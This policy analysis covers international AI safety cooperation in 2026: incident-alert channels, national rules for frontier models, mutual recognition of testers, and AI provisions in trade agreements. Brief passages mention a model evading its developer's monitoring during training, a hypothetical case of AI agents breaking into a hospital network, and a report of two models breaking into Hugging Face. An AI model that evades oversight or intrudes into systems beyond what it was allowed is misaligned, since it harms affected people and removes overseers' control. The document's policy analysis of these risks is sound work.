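The first commitment includes the shared public repository for non-sensitive evaluation findings. It could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. Countries without a large testing body would probably gain most, since they could reuse methods they can't afford to develop.

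The signatories did not define "non-sensitive", so each will presumably decide for itself. For example, other testers could learn how to attack a model from a detailed red-teaming protocol, but so could anyone else who read it. Cautious signatories might fill the repository with harmless summaries. The Declaration also doesn't specify who will run the repository or when it will open.

The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", but they don't create one. They recognise the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information on serious ones, and exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

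Building on existing arrangements still makes sense. National cyber security teams already exchange warnings at all hours, and many AI incidents will look to them like ordinary intrusions at first. They may be less prepared for an incident with no outside victim, such as a model that evades its developer's monitoring during training. Only the developer may know about such an incident, which makes company signatures valuable. Policy makers also promised secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could help if a company would rather not report.

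The governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Scott (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Declaration, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce its commitments. Only four of the Network's ten members signed. The Declaration remains open to others, and because Anthropic and OpenAI signed, it covers some of the most capable American models even without the American government. But those companies made a political promise, which they can drop without breaking any law.

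The repository and the alert system have been promised but not yet delivered. The Declaration was less than a month old at the start of December, so it is too early to expect much.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China had agreed on their own warning channel a few weeks before the Paris meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The proposal did not cover American export controls on chips.

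The US and China announced an agreement on AI safety after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The visit brought no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

The two official statements differ slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council as promising it "in November 2026". The White House also wrote "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", and the State Council wrote "AI incidents". The two terms seem to mean the same thing, but neither statement defines which incidents count.

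China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials already had a working relationship and a scheduled meeting, which was apparently enough to start the dialogue, though no AI clause in a trade agreement required it.

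On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, and described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

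Those details will decide whether the channel works. Suppose an American company finds on a Saturday night that its AI agents have broken into a Chinese hospital's network. Someone in Washington must decide whether this is serious enough to report and how much to reveal about the model. Someone in Beijing must then judge whether it was an accident. An early warning makes the innocent explanation easier to believe, but it also reveals to a rival what the model can do and how the company lost control of it. Both governments may be tempted to wait until they know more, but by then the other side may have found the intrusion and drawn its own conclusions.

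An earlier attempt at dialogue shows how fragile such contacts can be. American and Chinese officials first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of American administration, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A White House official and an acting special envoy had led the American side. The new line might last longer if a permanent office with career staff ran it.

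It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As he described it, this goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. Neither account mentions a separate session of officials on testing or incidents.

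The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, at the G20 summit.

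## How could different national AI rules be made to fit together?

A government that receives a foreign test result still has to decide what the result counts for under its own rules. Those rules differ widely. Some governments require frontier developers to test their models and can fine them if they don't, while others rely on developers' promises.

### What does each government require?

This was roughly the position in late 2026:

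| | Who must test | Who checks | What developers must report | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Developers of models that could cause large-scale harm | The European Commission's AI Office | Technical documents and serious incidents | Large fines, or removal of the model from the market |
| **United States** | Nobody under federal law | Auditors that companies hire, and federal agencies if companies volunteer a model | Nothing under federal law | No set penalty, though officials have used export controls |
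| **United Kingdom** | Nobody by law | The AI Security Institute, by agreement with developers | Nothing specific to frontier models | Nothing specific to frontier models |
| **China** | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | The Cyberspace Administration | A security assessment and details of the algorithm | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |
| **Japan** | Nobody by law | The government, which may look into serious cases | Information the government asks for | Advice and publicity, but no fines |
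| **South Korea** | Developers of models above a computing threshold | The science ministry | Results of risk assessments and the steps taken | Orders to correct, then fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The EU has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, access and evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026).

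The heaviest duties under the EU's AI Act apply to developers of models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must address risks such as cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The Commission may struggle to use all this power. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Still, the Commission is better placed than in the spring, when it had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It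 confirmed an agreement on 1 June, about two months after the model's launch, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

### How voluntary is the American system?

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that set up voluntary testing. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order says that none of this authorises compulsory licensing. By 10 September the White House had not published the resulting framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

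On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review both internal and external auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

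The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

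"Voluntary" is a bit misleading, though. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reported that in June the Commerce Department used an export control order to make Anthropic take two of its top models offline. Later that month the government got OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners, with officials approving each one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the same outlet that companies can't really refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk. Foreign regulators might find this harder to work with than a strict law, because they can't predict what Washington will ask for.

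Bills that would create binding federal rules, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, are pending in Congress. Some states have acted first. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### Where do the rules clash?

Most of these rules don't contradict each other, but a pass in one country may mean little in another.

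South Korea's safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face European duties but not Korean ones.

The tests also cover different risks. Under a Chinese national standard, companies check a generative AI service against 31 risks, the first of which is content that violates "core socialist values". A model could pass that part of the assessment and still give useful advice on making a pathogen. A British tester would want to know about the pathogen advice but would have no use for the results on socialist values.

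Governments can make their AI rules fit together in four main ways. To see how these approaches differ, suppose a Korean developer has assessed a large new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, as Korean law requires, and now wants to release it in the EU.

### Common international standards

A common standard would work like this:

1. National standards bodies send experts to an international committee, which drafts and votes on a standard.
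2. Korea and the EU each refer to the standard in their own rules.
3. The developer follows it once and shows the same records to both regulators.

In the EU, a developer that follows an official European standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the regulator assumes the developer has met the legal duties the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise.

The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023. It describes how a company should manage AI, including how it assigns responsibility for risks and reviews its own work. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

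Such a certificate shows that a company has a process for managing risks, but not how dangerous any particular model is or what test score should stop a release. ISO/IEC 42001 also wasn't enough for Europe, whose standards bodies drafted a separate quality-management standard to match the AI Act. *EU’s AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine) singles out the Act's quality-management requirement for high-risk systems as a possibly onerous barrier to entering the European market, so having two standards on nearly the same subject is unhelpful.

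Standards are also slow to write, often taking an international committee about three years, and a test of hacking ability could be useless by then. Standards would probably work better if they covered things that change slowly, such as how to record a test and report uncertainty, and left the test questions to documents that the safety institutes can revise quickly.

### Published tables that map one framework onto another

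Governments can leave both sets of rules as they are and publish a table showing where they match, often called a crosswalk:

1. Officials list every requirement in each framework.
2. They match each one with its nearest counterpart and mark the match as full, partial or missing.
3. They publish the table and update it when either side changes its rules.
4. The Korean developer reuses its evidence where the match is full and does extra work only where it isn't.

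In October 2023, the American standards agency NIST and Singapore published a crosswalk, a document showing how NIST's framework for managing AI risk corresponds to AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. NIST and Japan have since mapped their frameworks to each other too. The mapping was easier because all of these frameworks were voluntary.

Binding rules can be mapped in the same way. Here is a simplified comparison of California's law with the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they meet the AI Act:

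| Duty | EU code of practice | California | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Send it to the AI Office | Publish it | Partial: similar content, different audience |
| Incident reports | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Partial: different deadlines and definitions |
| Outside evaluators | Expected, with exceptions | Not required | Missing |

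A developer might be able to use one well-written safety plan in both places, but it needs to find an outside evaluator for Europe.

A crosswalk between two sets of rules takes little work and doesn't require either government to give up control. But it has no legal effect unless a regulator agrees to accept the matched evidence, and officials can only map rules they can read. Because the American testing framework is secret and its threshold is classified, only a small group of people can compare it with the EU's code. Publishing even the non-sensitive parts of the framework would help more than another declaration in favour of interoperability.

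### Recognising foreign test bodies

Each country can keep its own rules but let a body in the other country test against them. This is the usual form of mutual recognition for manufactured goods. It concerns conformity assessment, meaning the testing, inspection or certification that shows a product meets a rule:

1. The EU and Korea agree which products and rules the arrangement covers.
2. Each names an authority to vet test bodies in its own territory.
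3. A Korean body that passes the vetting tests the model against the *European* rule.
4. The EU accepts the result as if a European body had produced it.
5. Either side can challenge a test body and suspend it.

Under mutual recognition, a developer still has to meet two sets of rules, but it can deal with one tester who speaks its language and already has access to the model. Li and Tanita (2024) argue in *AI-Related Disciplines* that harmonising or mutually recognising AI standards through trade agreements would make it cheaper for AI companies to enter new markets. The EU already has mutual recognition agreements with the United States, Japan, Canada and others for goods such as radio equipment or medicines, but none covers frontier models.

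### Why doesn't the EU's third-country provision help?

Under Article 39 of the AI Act, the EU may authorise a test body in a non-EU country to do the work of a European one if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the same or equivalent requirements. The Act's preamble also encourages the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements.

But Article 39 concerns "notified bodies", the organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications, scoring people for loans or assisting in surgery, as the European Commission's *AI Act* explains. Developers can usually check even these systems themselves. Outside certification is mainly for certain biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it, such as medical devices. The EU has also postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

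General-purpose models come under a different part of the Act, which has no certificates or notified bodies. The developer evaluates its own model, and the AI Office supervises it directly, so there is no European test body whose role a Korean one could take over.

There may be a way around this without changing the law. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the code of practice expects developers to use outside evaluators in many cases. A qualified Korean institute might do either job if the Commission or the developer chose it. The AI Office would still decide what the results meant, so this would be cooperation on evidence rather than legal recognition.

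### Recognising foreign rules as equivalent

The most ambitious approach is for the EU to accept that a developer that complies with Korean law has done enough:

1. The EU specifies the outcome it wants, for example that developers find and reduce serious cyber risks before release.
2. It examines whether Korea's law achieves that outcome, including how Korea enforces it.
3. It issues a decision treating compliance in Korea as compliance in the EU.
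4. It reviews the decision regularly and can withdraw it.

No two countries have made their frontier AI rules fit together. On a smaller scale, within the United States, California's law lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Congress has not passed such a rule, so the provision has had little to apply to.

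Privacy law shows the risk of relying on equivalence. The EU lets companies send personal data freely to countries whose data protection it considers adequate, and it approved Japan in 2019. But the EU's top court struck down two similar arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, partly because of American surveillance. Thousands of companies had relied on those arrangements.

The EU could hardly recognize US federal rules on frontier AI as equivalent to its own, because the US has no binding ones. Korea is a better candidate, but its maximum fine of about $20,000 would be a serious obstacle because that amount is negligible for a large developer.

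### How many agreements would it take?

The Network described earlier has ten members, but France belongs to the EU and doesn't make its own trade agreements, which leaves nine separate trade jurisdictions. If each pair signed its own recognition agreement, there would be 36 agreements.

Nine jurisdictions would need 36 bilateral agreements to cover every pair, while a common scheme would need one text with nine signatures. Adding a tenth jurisdiction would require nine more bilateral agreements, for a total of 45, but only one more signature on the common text. Governments would also have to revise whatever they signed as testing methods changed, and revising 36 agreements every year or two is not realistic.

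The figure of 36 somewhat overstates the problem, because two countries without frontier developers have little to recognise. If only four of the nine had developers whose models mattered abroad, the other five would not need the ten agreements among themselves, but the remaining 26 would still be a lot.

A common scheme requires every member to accept the same text, so one reluctant government can delay the rest. A few willing governments could avoid this by starting without the others, as medical device regulators did.

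### What can AI learn from medical devices?

A company that makes pacemakers or insulin pumps used to face separate factory inspections from each country it sold to. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States set up the Medical Device Single Audit Program so that a single audit could replace many of these inspections. The program ran as a pilot from 2014 to 2016 and became fully operational in 2017.

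The manufacturer hires an auditing organisation that the regulators have approved. The auditor checks the factory against ISO 13485, an international quality management standard, and then against any extra requirements in the countries where the manufacturer sells. It grades each problem from 1 to 5 and sends its report to the regulators. If it finds a very serious problem, it must tell the regulators within five working days. The manufacturer has a smaller audit in each of the next two years, and then the cycle starts again.

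Several features seem to have made this work:

- **The countries already had a standard to build on.** They didn't need identical laws, since the auditor could add national requirements to a common base.
- **Regulators check the auditors.** They do this partly by watching audits take place.
- **Each regulator keeps its own decisions.** The United States uses the reports in place of routine inspections but can still inspect a factory when it suspects a problem.
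- **One country made it compulsory.** Canada has required the audit for most devices since 2019, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to join.

The programme also grew without waiting for everyone. The EU, one of the largest markets, has taken part only as an observer.

The comparison with AI is only partial, because the programme audits how a company makes its devices and each country still decides whether to approve a particular device. The closest equivalent for AI would be an audit of how well a developer guards its model weights, whether it follows its own safety plan, and how it handles incidents. These change more slowly than models do, and an auditor can check them without discovering anything as dangerous as a new way to break a safeguard.

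The White House accord could be an inexpensive place to try this, because six companies are about to hire auditors anyway. If those auditors added a section on the EU's code of practice and another on Korean law, three governments could use the same report. As far as is publicly known, nobody has proposed this to the companies. It would only be worth doing if the audits were good.

### Would developers pick the weakest tester?

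If every country accepts results from any approved tester, developers have a reason to choose the tester least likely to find problems. Testers then have a reason to be lenient, because strict ones lose customers. Countries might even compete to host the most lenient testers.

Two people who work for audit firms have raised a version of this worry about the White House accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers would gain from strict entry requirements, but the evidence from other industries supports their view.

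In 2012, undercover reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph found a European test body willing to certify an invented hip implant that resembled recalled models. European regulators had to accept certificates from any approved body, so one lax body was a problem for the whole continent. The EU has since introduced joint inspections of test bodies and unannounced factory visits.

There is also good experimental evidence on how to make audits more accurate. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year trial with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that were required to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor, and many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid the auditors from a central fund, and rechecked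 a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

A recognition scheme for AI could copy most of this. A regulator or joint committee could assign the tester, or at least limit the developer's choice to a short list. Developers could pay into a common fund so that no tester depended on one customer. Safety institutes could repeat some of the tests themselves. If they rechecked each assessment with a probability of 10%, a tester that did 20 assessments a year would have about an 88% chance of being rechecked at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). Because there are few frontier models, the institutes could probably recheck a much larger share.

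Rechecking works only if the second tester has the same access to the model and enough skill to notice what the first one missed. Skilled testers are scarce, and random assignment is less useful if only three organisations can do the work. A common scheme should probably begin with a small number of testers that every participating government has examined, and let each government refuse a result if it explains why. Developers would have less certainty than under full recognition, but governments will be reluctant to join if they can't refuse a bad test.

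## What do trade agreements already say about AI?

Governments could write any of these schemes into a trade agreement, but so far they have promised much less. Between ten and twenty trade agreements mention AI, depending on who counts and how, and in them governments usually promise to try to cooperate on ethics and governance. None of the five main texts compared below mentions joint research on AI safety or joint evaluation of models.

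### The first AI articles

The trade agreement that China and Mauritius signed in October 2019 was apparently the first to mention AI. It does so only in passing and gives neither government anything specific to do about AI.

Full articles on AI followed in 2020. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in June, and Australia and Singapore signed a digital economy agreement in August. The Australia–Singapore agreement took effect first, in December.

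Australia and Singapore have agreed that they "shall cooperate" on AI by sharing research and industry practices, promoting responsible use, and encouraging researchers and companies to work together. They also "shall endeavour" to collaborate on frameworks for governing AI and to take international principles into account. The first promise is firmer, but each government cooperates in line with its own policies, so either can do less by changing those policies.

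Australia and Singapore do most of the practical work under memoranda separate from their trade agreement. *Australia and Singapore Digital Economy Agreement*, a page from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, describes these memoranda, which cover AI and six other subjects. The first AI memorandum dates from March 2020, more than four months before ministers signed the trade agreement. The governments renewed it on 16 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Singapore-Australia Memorandum of Understanding on facilitating AI adoption*.

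In the renewed memorandum, published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the two governments say they want to realise the benefits of AI and "minimise any risks", and they link the memorandum to the trade agreement. The agreement may have helped to keep this cooperation going, but the two governments didn't need it to start cooperating.

The three DEPA countries promised a little less. They "shall endeavour" to promote ethical and governance frameworks for the "trusted, safe and responsible use" of AI, and to consider principles such as transparency and fairness. Their commitments don't include research. South Korea joined the agreement in 2024.

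Perhaps surprisingly, DEPA's dispute settlement covers its AI article but not its articles on data flows. The negotiators probably saw little risk in letting a panel rule on the AI article, because it only commits governments to try to meet its goals.

### Britain's agreements with Singapore and India

Britain and Singapore wrote a longer AI article in 2022. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's 2023 text of their digital economy agreement, they "shall endeavour, where appropriate" to develop frameworks for the ethical, trusted, safe and responsible development and use of AI. They make the same kind of promise to cooperate on AI in digital trade, which may include:

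- exchanging information on research, laws, enforcement and compliance;
- working on ethical use, unintended bias, industry-led technical standards and algorithmic transparency;
- encouraging joint research, investment and "test-bedding";
- taking part in international forums on AI and trade.

The first item is probably the most useful for safety. If Singapore found that a developer had misreported its test results, it could tell Britain under this item. "Test-bedding" usually means trying out a new product in realistic conditions. That could include safety tests, but the two governments put the term in the same phrase as "joint deployment", so they were probably thinking about getting products to market.

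Britain signed a trade agreement with New Zealand three days after the one with Singapore, and that also provides for cooperation on AI.

Britain's agreement with India, signed in July 2025, treats AI as one of several "emerging technologies", along with quantum technologies, sensors and others. In the UK Government's *Digital Trade* chapter of that agreement, AI appears by name only in the definitions. The cooperation article is otherwise close to the Singapore one, with a few changes:

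- The two governments dropped "where appropriate", which makes the promise slightly firmer.
- They dropped test-bedding and the reference to industry-led standards.
- They added another optional form of cooperation: playing an active role in developing international standards, regulations and conformity assessment procedures that "support the growth" of emerging technologies.

The last of these is the closest Britain and India come to the kind of cooperation a safety institute would want, because conformity assessment includes testing. But a standard that helps an industry grow does not necessarily make its products safer.

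Britain and India made a stronger promise elsewhere in the chapter. They "shall exchange information" on laws, regulations and policies relating to digital trade, rather than only "endeavour" to do so. If India proposed compulsory testing for AI services sold online, it would probably have to tell Britain. But the chapter sets no deadline, so India could wait until after it had passed the law.

Governments have been more specific about other digital subjects. Britain and Singapore must each give people some protection against unwanted marketing emails and, with limited exceptions, accept electronic trade documents. The cybersecurity work they list includes mutual recognition of a baseline security standard for internet-connected consumer devices. So negotiators can include a specific technical task when they have one in mind.

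In early 2022 they had nothing similar for AI models, and the first safety institutes were nearly two years away. That is a weaker excuse for the agreement with India, because by July 2025 Britain had a well-established institute and had taken part in joint tests with other countries. But the talks with India began in January 2022, and the negotiators may have settled the article early and not revised it.

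### Could Singapore enforce the British promise?

Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute finds that a new model can break into payment systems. Singapore asks for the results, and Britain refuses. Nothing in the AI article exempts it from dispute settlement, so Singapore might be able to bring a case. To win, it would have to show that:

1. cooperation was "appropriate" in this instance;
2. the request concerned digital trade and not just security in general;
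3. Britain had not really tried to cooperate, because a failed attempt can satisfy "endeavour";
4. Britain had to share these particular results, even though exchanging information is only one thing that cooperation "may include".

Britain could also rely on the treaty's security exceptions, since the results might help an attacker.

Singapore would first face another problem. The digital section, apart from its rules on open government data, excludes "information held or processed by or on behalf of a Party". The drafters presumably wanted to keep government records out of the rules on data flows, but read literally, the exclusion also covers the results of a government's AI tests. The EU–Singapore agreement has a similar exclusion, but the UK–India digital trade chapter doesn't.

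Singapore would almost certainly lose. Replacing "shall endeavour" with "shall" would not be enough to fix the clause, because the exclusion for government information would still apply.

### The EU and Singapore: AI safety as a defence

The European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* (2026) with Singapore, signed in 2025, has no article on AI cooperation. Instead, the parties "affirm" their Digital Partnership, a separate arrangement from February 2023, as the "key framework" for digital cooperation, including on AI. This affirmation doesn't oblige either party to meet or share documents under the partnership.

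AI also appears in a footnote, which probably has more legal effect. The agreement prohibits each side from restricting data flows in certain ways, for example by requiring companies to store data on local servers. A government can depart from this rule for a legitimate public policy objective, and the footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the possible objectives.

For example, the EU might require a developer to keep the logs of its dangerous-capability tests on European servers, where the AI Office could inspect them. If Singapore objected, the EU could point to AI safety as its reason. It would still have to show that the rule was not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism, and that it restricted data no more than necessary. The footnote would help the EU with the first step of its defence, because it wouldn't have to argue about whether AI safety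 is a legitimate aim. (A related exception in the article on source code can draw on the same list.)

The EU and Singapore recognised AI safety as a reason for a government to act alone, but they didn't promise to work on it together.

Other parts of the agreement could still support cooperation if the two sides wanted to use them:

- **Information.** The parties "shall exchange information" on regulatory matters in digital trade. AI is not on the list of subjects, but the list ends with "any other matters relevant for the development of digital trade".
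- **Recognition of tests.** They "shall endeavour" to use mechanisms for recognising conformity assessment results across borders, including for services in emerging areas of mutual interest. This could be a starting point for accepting each other's AI testers.
- **Confidentiality.** If one side gives the relevant committees confidential information, the other must keep it confidential. Neither side has to disclose information when this would be against the public interest or harm a company's legitimate commercial interests.

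The confidentiality rule would protect a developer's commercial information in AI test results about as well as it protects any other trade secret. But for something like a working jailbreak, governments would want the stricter handling rules that intelligence partners use.

### The five texts side by side

| Agreement | Verb used for AI | Subjects named | Committee | Dispute settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
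| **Australia–Singapore** (2020) | "Shall cooperate" on research and use; "shall endeavour" on governance | Ethics, governance frameworks, research, safe use | None in the AI article | No exemption in the AI article |
| **DEPA** (2020) | "Shall endeavour" | Ethics, governance frameworks, safe use | A joint committee for the whole agreement | Applies |
| **UK–Singapore** (2022) | "Shall endeavour, where appropriate" | Ethics, governance frameworks, standards, research, safe development and use, test-bedding | None in the AI article; a digital dialogue "at times agreeable" | No exemption in the AI article |
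| **UK–India** (2025) | "Shall endeavour" | Ethics, governance frameworks, standards, conformity assessment, research, safe use | Subcommittee on Trade in Services, for reviews | No exemption in the digital trade chapter |
| **EU–Singapore** (2025) | "Affirm" | None for cooperation; safe AI as a policy objective | Committee on Trade in Services, Investment and Government Procurement | Applies |

Even if an AI provision contains no exemption from dispute settlement, a panel may be unable to hear the case, because negotiators sometimes put exemptions in the separate dispute settlement chapter. This makes little difference in practice, since a panel can't do much with "shall endeavour" or "affirm" even if it has jurisdiction.

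All five texts contain the word "safe" in connection with AI, but none defines it. The word could mean that a chatbot doesn't give children bad advice, or that a frontier model doesn't help anyone make a biological weapon. The governments could keep every promise in the table without testing any models.

Singapore is a party to four of the five agreements and led part of each of the Network's three joint testing exercises. It has the trade negotiators and technical staff to connect the agreements with the testing. But the Network ran its tests without help from the agreements, so Singapore may not have seen much need to link them.

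The committees are also a poor fit for AI. In the UK–India agreement, the Subcommittee on Trade in Services may identify parts of the digital chapter and make recommendations when the governments review it, which they must do within five years of the agreement taking effect. Five years is a reasonable interval for rules on electronic signatures but a very long time for AI, since the oldest safety institutes are only three years old.

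### AI cooperation next to the trade deal

The United States has mostly kept AI cooperation out of its trade agreements. Neither the digital trade chapter of its agreement with Canada and Mexico nor its digital trade agreement with Japan, both in force since 2020, mentions AI. Its more recent bilateral deals focus on issues such as digital services taxes and data flows.

Washington has instead put AI in separate technology memoranda. President Trump signed one with Japan and one with South Korea in October 2025. *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments*, by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, describes the memoranda as nearly identical and focused on speeding up AI development and adoption. They also aim to align "pro-innovation" technology standards.

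A similar memorandum with Britain, from September 2025, came closer to safety testing. The two governments planned for their institutes to work together on measurement and standards for AI models, to better understand what the most advanced models can do, and to exchange staff. These plans are more relevant to frontier AI than anything in the table above, but they were not part of a trade agreement. Even so, Washington suspended the memorandum that December during a disagreement over trade.

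South Korea and Singapore are also using two documents. In March 2026 their leaders agreed to start talks on upgrading their 20-year-old trade agreement, partly to reflect technological advances, according to MLex's *South Korea, Singapore agree to upgrade AI, trade, tech cooperation* (2026). They signed a separate memorandum on AI at the same summit. The upgraded agreement could eventually include AI too, but the memorandum lets officials start work before the upgrade is finished.

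### The ASEAN agreement

The newest agreement to cover AI, and one of the largest, is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed in Manila on 14 November 2026. Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, describes it as the 11-member group's first standalone, legally binding digital economy agreement. It covers digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI.

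The text does not appear to be public as of early December, so outsiders can't yet check which verb the governments used for AI, or whether dispute settlement applies to it. Knowing that the agreement is "legally binding" doesn't settle the question, because the British and Singaporean promises on AI are also in a legally binding treaty.

Talks began in September 2023, after ASEAN's leaders adopted a statement on the agreement in Jakarta. Antara News (2026) reported that Indonesian minister Airlangga Hartarto expected the 21st round in May 2026 to be the last. He said the text was "not yet perfect" but that governments should finish it and review it periodically. Officials resolved the remaining issues in Manila at the end of that month. In its statement on the end of the talks, ASEAN (2026) mentioned AI only once, as an example of an emerging technology.

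Two sources give some indication of what the AI article contains. Writing before the text was final, JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, expected cooperation on AI to focus on capacity building rather than enforceable standards, partly because most member states have no AI regulations. *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, from ERIA, a research institute that advises governments in the region, found that only six ASEAN members had explicit AI strategies. It recommended putting AI commitments in the agreement to gain the benefits of AI and reduce its risks.

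AI is also not among the projects that ministers have mentioned first. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the early projects could include digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). These are all easier to agree on than AI, and businesses will notice the results sooner.

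The agreement lets countries that are ready start an initiative and others join later, which could suit AI well. For example, Singapore and one or two others could start exchanging evaluation methods without waiting for neighbours that have no AI strategy. As far as is publicly known, nobody has proposed this.

Working out the details may take a long time. Tech for Good Institute's *Substantial Conclusion, Substantial Work for ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement* points out that ASEAN's framework agreements usually need later protocols and annexes to define what each country must do. ASEAN's 1995 framework agreement on services went through ten packages of commitments between 1997 and 2018 before a new agreement replaced it. An AI annex that took even five years would be badly out of date by the time it was finished.

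ASEAN can also work on AI outside its trade agreement. The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* describes a roadmap for 2025 to 2030 that sorts countries into three levels of AI policy maturity and suggests steps for each. ASEAN has a working group on AI governance too. Members could do most of their AI cooperation there and use the trade agreement only for commitments that need legal force.

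The agreement's exact start date is unclear. Cepeda reports that Singapore's trade ministry said it would enter into force 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027. But Hartarto had described the 180 days as a target for every country to finish ratifying. Both accounts may be right if the treaty sets a fixed date and governments hope to be ready by then. An official quoted by BusinessWorld before the signing said the Philippines would have to ratify the agreement. If some countries ratify late, the agreement might apply to only part of the region at first.

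### How many agreements mention AI?

Published counts of trade agreements with AI provisions look inconsistent. The World Trade Organization found explicit AI provisions in about 2% of trade agreements in its 2025 count, and the United Nations found them in 2.5% in early 2025. Other studies counted 16 or 18 agreements.

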